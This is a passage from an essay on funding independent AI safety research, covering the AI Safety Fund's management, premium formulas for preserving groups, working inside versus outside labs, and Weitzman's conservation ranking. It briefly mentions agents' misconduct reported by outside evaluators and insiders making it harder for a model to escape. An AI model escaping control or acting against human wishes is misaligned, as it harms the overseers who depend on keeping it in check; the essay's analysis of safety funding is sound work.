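Control over independent research money can also pass to the labs by administrative accident. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million to support independent research and outside evaluations of frontier models. Its money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has managed the fund since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

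The fund has continued and announced new grantees in December 2025. There is no sign that the Forum has used its position to avoid awkward research, and it may know better than Meridian did which questions are urgent. The Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. This could be a sensible use of a small budget, but it means a body founded by four AI companies decides which bottlenecks are urgent.

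Meridian's closure is a useful warning because no research group had to close or sell out, so a count of surviving safety institutions would not have shown the change. A funder that wants to protect independence should therefore find out who would take over if a grant manager failed, and ideally name an independent successor in the original agreement.

### Paying critics without owning them

The usual remedy is to give groups unconditional funding for several years. Once a donor has paid a three-year grant in full, a fall in a lab's share price can't reduce it, and the donor can't take it back if offended. A promised grant is less secure, because if the donor sells stock to make each year's payment, the third payment still depends on the stock's price.

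This remedy conflicts with the theory of option value, under which the invented group was worth keeping only because the funder could stop paying if no need appeared. An unconditional grant removes that ability. There may be no way to give the group full independence while the funder keeps full flexibility.

A reserve is a reasonable compromise because it protects the group from a sudden loss of funding but leaves the funder mostly free to stop. The funder could renew grants every two years and also give the group a year's running costs to spend if any funder cuts it off. The group could then publish something its donors hated and still have 12 months to find new ones. For a group that costs $10 million a year, the reserve would be a one-time payment of $10 million, which could pass to another independent group if the first one closed.

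Having several funders also helps if their wealth doesn't depend on the same companies. Suppose a group has three funders, each with a 30% chance of withdrawing after a controversial report. If they decide independently, the chance that all three withdraw is 2.7%. If all three are Anthropic employees who hold the same shares and talk regularly, it could be close to 30%. Donors who pool their money in one fund provide less protection than donors who each choose their own grantees. The AI Safety Fund had donors with no obvious stake in the labs, but the labs' industry body still took over its management.

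Lab-linked money doesn't always stop groups from criticising the people who pay them. Transformer published its essay on the field's conflicts of interest although Coefficient Giving is its main funder. METR and Redwood accepted $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI and then described misconduct by OpenAI's agents at length. But if a group dropped a project because it feared a donor's reaction, outsiders would see no sign of it, just as they see no sign of the research that OpenAI's staff reportedly never started.

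### How high q might be

We can split q into the probability that a capable team is free, the probability that it gets enough access if it is free, and the probability that it publishes what it finds if it has access. These multiply, so if any one of them is low, q is low even when the other two are high.

In 2026 METR found people for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the chance that a team is available might be 0.8, though the new audits could lower it. The chance of honest publication might also be 0.8. METR published both times, but it accepted redactions each time and admitted that its relationships with companies had affected some decisions. The chance of access depends almost entirely on the lab, and might be 0.9 when the lab wants outside help and 0.2 when it doesn't. Multiplying these guesses gives a q of about 0.58 with a willing lab and 0.13 with an unwilling one. If half of future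 emergencies involve a willing lab, the average is about 0.35.

Two successful invitations are very weak evidence for these guesses, and both came from labs that chose to issue them. An outside group shut out by a lab might still test the lab's released models, which would make 0.13 too low. For a failed research agenda, where access matters less, q could be much higher. Under these guesses, a legal right of access that raised the 0.2 to 0.7 would help more than making sure that a team was always free. The first would lift the average from 0.35 to 0.51, and the second would lift it only to 0.44.

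If four groups share a funder whose withdrawal would disable them all, keeping all four raises the chance that some group can act by less than their separate values of q suggest.

Better evidence will be available soon, once the six companies have hired their auditors. Outsiders can then ask whether each auditor may publish without the company's approval, and who can end the contract. Funders could also ask the groups they support to keep a private record of every refused request for access, every change a lab wanted, and every project they dropped because of how a lab or donor might react. A few years of these records would be better evidence about q than the published reports, if the groups trusted their funders enough to keep them honestly.

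## How large a premium the argument supports

The last number a funder needs to limit the premium is q, the chance that a preserved group could act when needed. In the invented example, the group costs 10 a period and does work worth 6, so keeping it open means paying a premium of 4. That makes sense only if losing the group would cost more than 4 on average.

### Setting a ceiling

The original example left out rebuilding. Now suppose a funder who has closed the group can build a replacement if a serious need appears. Let p be the probability that the need appears next period, G the value of the original group's work in that case, d the rebuild fraction, and R the cost of rebuilding in a hurry, beyond ordinary running costs.

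If the need appears, the original group delivers G and a replacement delivers d × G. Both cost the same to run, so the running costs cancel out. Keeping the original is better by the value the replacement fails to deliver, (1 − d) × G, plus R. The funder gets this advantage only with probability p, so the premium should not exceed

p × [(1 − d) × G + R]

With p = 0.2, G = 40 and R = 5, the ceiling is 3 if d is 0.75 and 5 if d is 0.5. A premium of 4 is worth paying only if d is below 0.625.

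The formula holds only if the replacement would be worth building. It would cost 15 (10 to run and 5 extra), so d must be above 0.375. Below that, the funder wouldn't rebuild, and the ceiling stays at 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 6 however low d is.

The calculation so far assumes that the original group will certainly work when called on. If it works only with probability q, and nobody can rebuild it, the ceiling on the premium is 0.2 × q × 30, so a premium of 4 requires q to be above two-thirds. This assumes the funder finds out whether the group is usable before paying next period's running costs of 10. If the funder has to pay first, q must be above three-quarters.

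The table combines the earlier guesses for d and q and assumes a replacement would be as likely as the original to get access and publish honestly.

| Highest premium worth paying | q = 1 | q = 0.58 (willing lab) | q = 0.35 (average emergency) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A team is ready to move (d = 0.8) | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| The funder recruits people one at a time (d = 0.4) | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
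| Nobody can rebuild in time (d = 0) | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

No figure reaches 4 unless the group is certain to be usable. On these guesses, the funder should close the invented group, but it could justify a premium of about 2 for a similar group whose everyday work was worth 8. The premium would then top up a group whose work nearly justifies its cost, rather than rescue one whose present work is worth little.

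All of these numbers are illustrative. The most important is p, because the ceiling is proportional to p and nobody knows p to within a factor of ten. With d at 0.5, cutting p from 0.2 to 0.02 cuts the ceiling from 5 to 0.5, whereas raising R from 5 to 7 adds only 0.4. It is also easy to overestimate p by using the chance of any AI emergency instead of the chance that the world will need this particular group. If there is a 20% chance of an emergency but only a quarter of emergencies would call for this group's skills, p is 0.05 and the ceiling is 1.25.

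G depends on which other groups are still working. In the earlier example of independent checks, losing one of two groups raised the chance of missing a flaw by 24 percentage points, while losing one of five raised it by 1.5. If avoiding the 24-point increase is worth a G of 40, avoiding the 1.5-point increase is worth less than 3, which wouldn't cover the group's running costs. Any premium is therefore hard to defend for a group with four good substitutes.

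### The case for working inside the labs

The formula counts only money, but researchers are scarcer than money, and each one kept outside the labs is one fewer inside them. With d at 0.5 and q at 1, keeping the group open is worth only 1 more than closing it (the ceiling of 5 minus the premium of 4). If the staff would otherwise join a frontier lab, the lab would pay them. The funder should then let them go if their safety work there would be worth more than 1, which is a sixth of what they produce outside.

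They could easily manage that with a lab's models and computing power. A commenter on *Have we already lost? Part 2: Reasons for Doom* pointed out that most of the worrying behaviours don't exist in small models, which makes those behaviours much harder to study from outside a lab.

Some jobs, such as Carlsmith's work on Claude's character, exist only in a lab. An outsider could write and publish better guidance for Claude, but only Anthropic can train Claude to follow it. After years of writing about AI developers from a distance, Carlsmith also wanted to see what it would take to put his ideas about alignment into practice.

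A few insiders might matter a great deal at a careless company. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who made the 2.5-month estimate of how far outsiders lag behind, imagined a company in a hurry where only ten employees take seriously the risk of AI acting against human wishes. They can't slow anyone down, so they have to choose safeguards that take few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way. They could still collect evidence of danger and make it harder for a model to escape. Shlegeris thought they could substantially reduce the risk, and that the larger number of worried people outside should produce research for them to use. An independent group's work might then achieve very little if nobody inside the company was willing to adopt it. This is a fairly strong endorsement of having people in the labs, since Shlegeris himself works at an independent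 nonprofit.

Insiders may influence more than their own projects. According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments for managing the risks of more capable models, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within about a year. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at OpenAI and Anthropic and reshaping both companies.

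An insider can gain influence even by resigning. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention to AI risk over the following days, though calls for a slowdown by the heads of AI companies also contributed. The same warning from someone who had never worked at a lab would probably have attracted less attention.

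A lab researcher can also fund outside work through donations. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's announcement said the company matches later employees' donations one for one, on up to a quarter of their shares. A later employee with $2 million of shares who donated a quarter of them could therefore direct $1 million to charity. Early employees get a three-for-one match on up to half of their shares.

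### Reasons to spread researchers out

An extra safety researcher is worth less to a lab that already has hundreds than to one with few. When readers asked Shlegeris whether fewer safety staff should quit, he replied that his argument didn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place. If the value of a safety team rose with the square root of its size, ten people would add more than four times as much to a team of ten as to a team of 300. That supports sending researchers to labs that employ few of them, but gives little support to closing an independent group so that its staff can join the largest safety team in the industry.

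The ten insiders might also be less powerful than Shlegeris hoped. He sometimes imagined them having 3% of the company's computing power, but a commenter with experience at Google thought 0.3% more likely and could think of almost no useful safeguard that wouldn't make someone else's work harder. Another commenter warned that a company might learn to avoid hiring people worried about safety. If these objections are right, a careless company will change mainly under outside pressure, such as a law or a damaging independent report.

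Labs also have a mixed record of setting an example for one another. *Have we already lost? Part 2* argues that most of the policies that followed Anthropic's were substantially less strict, and that Anthropic has since loosened its own. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reports that Shaya Zarkesh wrote to his former colleagues at Anthropic that high standards at one company may have little effect on rivals that don't trust it.

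Much of the disagreement is about how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches, while things look "rather grim for everyone" to someone who thinks they are much harder than that. A funder who is unsure which view is right has a reason to keep supporting other approaches, because Anthropic's own staff may be the last to find out that its approach has failed. The company also can't count on the wider safety movement's support. In November, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described it as losing allies that had helped to make it.

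Carlsmith accepted much of the case against concentration before he joined Anthropic. He listed groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company and too much dependence on a single organisation, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on making the concentration worse. The job seemed to him valuable enough to outweigh that harm. He may well be right, but if every good researcher reasons the same way, each sensible move makes the field a little more dependent on one company.

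He took more care than most to stay independent. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear he speaks only for himself. He decided to accept company shares for now, but acknowledged that they could bias him. One commenter objected that people who judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose large sums if they decide it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that his shares hadn't noticeably affected what he argued for internally, but conceded that outsiders had little reason to take his word for it. Part of the case for a premium is that independent institutions employ people whose judgement doesn't require this kind of trust.

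Konwinski argues for broad participation by citing medicine and aviation, which became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions. Lab researchers can challenge one another, but usually in private. Governments also need advice from people who understand AI and don't work for the companies they regulate. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as labs draw professors and students away from universities, society could lose the expertise to govern what the labs build.

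Despite these arguments, the case for lab work is still convincing for a researcher whose project needs a model's internals or whose prospective employer has few safety staff. But a funder should compare the outside group with the specific jobs its staff would take, since the best safety job at any lab could be far more useful than those.

### Avoiding lab work altogether

Some people think safety researchers shouldn't work at the labs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* accepts that most jobs there speed up the development of dangerous systems, and *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* extends the objection to the safety teams, arguing that they can't catch up because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more outside systems. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into better products.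 Research on a dangerous capability may inspire a colleague to build it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as an alignment technique, but *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* acknowledges that it arguably sped up the whole field. The guide still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway, since the person a lab prefers will probably do it better than the replacement. The same reasoning implies that if the lab's preferred candidate turns down a safety job, the work will probably be done less well.

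Carlsmith replies that restraining AI development mainly provides time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that labs can promote restraint themselves, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

The worry about helping product teams also applies to independent research. A lab can use a nonprofit's paper on inspecting models to build a better product, just as it can use its own staff's work. Anyone who rejects lab safety research for this reason should also avoid funding similar work outside labs, and pay instead for audits, policy research or the study of how to slow development down. If they are right that lab safety work achieves nothing, the funder needn't subtract anything from the ceiling for the lab work lost by keeping researchers away.

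### When time is short

*Have we already lost? Part 2* concluded in April 2026 that AI was progressing too fast to rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. If the most dangerous period is only a few years away, a lost group may have no time to recover. Short timelines also leave less time to use whatever the funder has preserved, so they don't settle the case for a premium, though its supporters often treat them as decisive.

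For example, suppose the need lasts two years instead of four. Recruiting a replacement one person at a time takes two and a half years, and the funder gets six months' warning. The replacement would arrive just as the need ended, so d falls from 0.4 to zero. But the original group also has half as long to be useful, so G falls from 40 to 20, and the group's running costs in the emergency fall from 10 to 5. The ceiling drops from 5.8 to 3, even though rebuilding in time has become impossible. p would have to rise from 20% to about 39% to restore the original ceiling.

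A funder pays the premium every year until the need appears, so p is the chance that it appears in the coming year. If d is 0.5 and G is the full 40, a yearly chance of 5% supports a premium of 1.25 and implies an average wait of 20 years. A yearly chance of 20% supports a premium of 5 and implies an average wait of five years. A funder who expects the need to appear soon can afford a higher annual premium because they expect to pay it for fewer years.

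The overall effect of short timelines depends on the group. One that has a tested method and a lab's trust could help this year, and short timelines probably strengthen the case for keeping it. A training programme whose first senior researchers would emerge in 2032 becomes much less valuable, unless progress slows. Slow theoretical research also loses value, although AI agents might let a small team finish years of work in months. Short timelines also make a researcher more useful at a lab if they can improve the safeguards on the next model, but not if they would spend a year learning how the company works.

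### Weak groups and worthwhile ones

Any struggling group can claim that the world will need it one day. Strong groups can usually raise money for their present work, so many of the groups that ask for a premium will not be very good. *Have we already lost? Part 2* observes that several ambitious research programmes, including parts of interpretability, had not produced major results by 2026. Some may be a breakthrough away from success and others may never work, and funders struggle to tell them apart.

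Suppose a third of the groups asking for help would be worth 40 in an emergency and the rest only 12. If nobody could rebuild them and all were usable, the good groups would justify a premium of 6 and the weak ones 0.4, an average of about 2.3. A funder who couldn't tell them apart shouldn't pay 4 for any of them. A perfect review would let the funder support only the good groups, gaining 2 on each, so it would be worth up to 0.67 per applicant.

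Real reviews make mistakes, but a funder can ask whether other teams use a group's methods and would want to hire its people. It can also agree in advance on an end date for the premium. Keeping a weak group can be harmful, because its staff could be doing more useful work and its reports could give false reassurance.

Conservationists face a similar choice when they can't save every species. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, offered them a ranking rule. In words, each species' priority is

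(distinctiveness + direct value) × gain in survival chance ÷ cost

Distinctiveness measures how much a species differs from its relatives. Weitzman's earlier *What to Preserve?* separates distinctiveness from direct benefits, such as the whooping crane's beauty. Likewise, fame or an inspiring mission doesn't make an AI safety group distinctive. The four groups in the table are invented.

| Group | Distinctiveness + value | Gain in survival chance | Cost | Priority |
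| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University group with an unusual method | 20 + 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Nonprofit that resembles three others and is short of money | 2 + 15 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nonprofit losing its staff to labs | 15 + 25 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Famous nonprofit with several donors | 5 + 40 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.18 |

The famous nonprofit does the most valuable work but has the lowest priority, because it would almost certainly survive without help. The group losing staff to labs ranks low because money does little to keep them. The premium formula should also account for how much the money changes the chance of survival, since as written it applies only to a group that is certain to close without the premium and certain to survive with it. If the premium raises the chance of survival from 70% to 100%, a ceiling of 5 falls to 1.5.

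Weitzman also found that the best plan is "extreme", giving full protection to a few species and leaving the rest to take their chances. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) gives the example of two species, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with a 1% chance. If the same money would raise either chance by one percentage point, Noah should spend it on the safer species.

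Weitzman's comparison of species to libraries shows why. Suppose each library has 10 books found nowhere else, and both have copies of another 100. The extra point protects the safer library's 10 unique books and also the shared ones, which the other library will almost certainly lose. This saves 0.01 × (10 + 0.99 × 100), or 1.09 books on average. Helping the fragile library saves only 0.11, because the shared books are already nearly safe. For knowledge that many safety groups hold, a funder may therefore do best to make one strong group very secure. A fragile group deserves help mainly for knowledge that no other group has.

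The result depends on each added point of survival probability costing the same. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, note that for threatened Australian birds each added point costs more as the risk of extinction approaches zero, and that the extreme policy may not be best when costs rise this way. A research group's first year of reserves probably adds more security than its fifth, so spreading money across several groups could still be sensible.

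Courtois and colleagues also showed that priorities can reverse when species affect one another. Protecting a prey species can also save its predator, and when a plant and its pollinator depend on each other, the money should go to whichever helps the other more. A university group that trains researchers for five nonprofits may likewise deserve a larger premium than any of them. If a new institute can grow only by hiring from existing groups, its priority should be lower to reflect the damage to them.

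Actual conservation spending looks quite different from Weitzman's list. Moore, Stokes and colleagues found in *Noah’s Ark in a Warming World* that Chinook salmon and steelhead, two fish with great commercial and recreational value, received about 32% of spending under the US Endangered Species Act from 1993 to 2016. Vertebrates generally received far more than plants or insects. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's official priority numbers put degree of threat first and distinctiveness last, whereas Weitzman's rule gives a species no priority just for being close to extinction. AI safety donors could make both mistakes, by funding groups because they are popular or because they are about to close.

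### Cheaper ways to keep the option

A funder could also keep only part of the group, such as three of ten researchers, including those whom labs trust and who know how to train others. If this core team cost 3 and did work worth 1.5, the premium would be 1.5 instead of 4. Expanding it in an emergency might cost an extra 2, compared with 5 for starting again. With p at 0.2, a core team that could recover three-quarters of the original group's emergency value would be worth 2.1 overall (−1.5 + 0.2 × (30 − 10 − 2)), compared with 2 for keeping everyone and 1 for closing the group and rebuilding it at d = 0.5. The core team stops being the best choice if it can recover less than about 74%, which could happen if three people were too few to attract others or keep their skills up to date.

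Records cost even less, but they must improve the replacement enough to justify the spending. In the example, each unit spent on an archive must raise d by 0.125 to break even (0.2 × 0.125 × 40 = 1). The three-month handover proposed earlier for a closing group would cost 2.5, so it would have to raise d by about 0.31 if the archive were useful for only one period. A lighter version might be better value. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recorded nearly four hours of conversation and were glad to have some of Redwood's history in public. Even that took five months to release because editing was slow, so a group that expects to close should probably start early.

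Researchers who leave for a lab could keep a right to return. A university can grant leave, and a nonprofit could promise to hold a job open for two years. This costs little while people are away. But a commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, and *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* warns of "golden handcuffs", pay that makes people stay longer than they think they should. It also warns that outside evaluators may be wary of someone who still owns shares in a lab. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. A useful right to return would need the lab's written promise not to use similar incentives, and a plan for selling the shares.

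Such rights could also fail when several people must return together. If a team needs at least three of its five former members, and each has an independent 60% chance of coming back, enough will return 68% of the time. If their lab tries to keep its staff in an emergency and this lowers each person's chance to 30%, enough will return only 16% of the time. Carlsmith has a private version of this arrangement, since he plans to keep his finances in a state that would let him leave comfortably.

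An endowment gives a group the most independence, but it is expensive. At a 4% return after inflation, a group that costs 10 a year needs an endowment of 250 to run forever, and a core team that costs 3 a year needs 75. If a crisis came in the next few years, nearly all of that money would still be invested. The funder also loses its freedom to stop paying. A funder that expects the decisive period soon would do better to give the core team 15 to spend over five years.

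A seed fund keeps money ready for new groups instead of preserving old ones. It is most useful when nobody knows which danger will appear. If there are ten possible dangers, each with a 2% chance of appearing next period and each needing a different group, keeping all ten groups would cost 40 in premiums. With d at 0.5 and R at 5, closing them and rebuilding whichever one was needed would lose 5 on average (10 × 0.02 × 25). The funder could spend the difference on existing work or save it.

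That calculation is too optimistic if all ten groups close at once, because d would then fall for each of them. Paying for a few core teams as well would help, especially if they agreed in advance to lend experienced people to the new groups.
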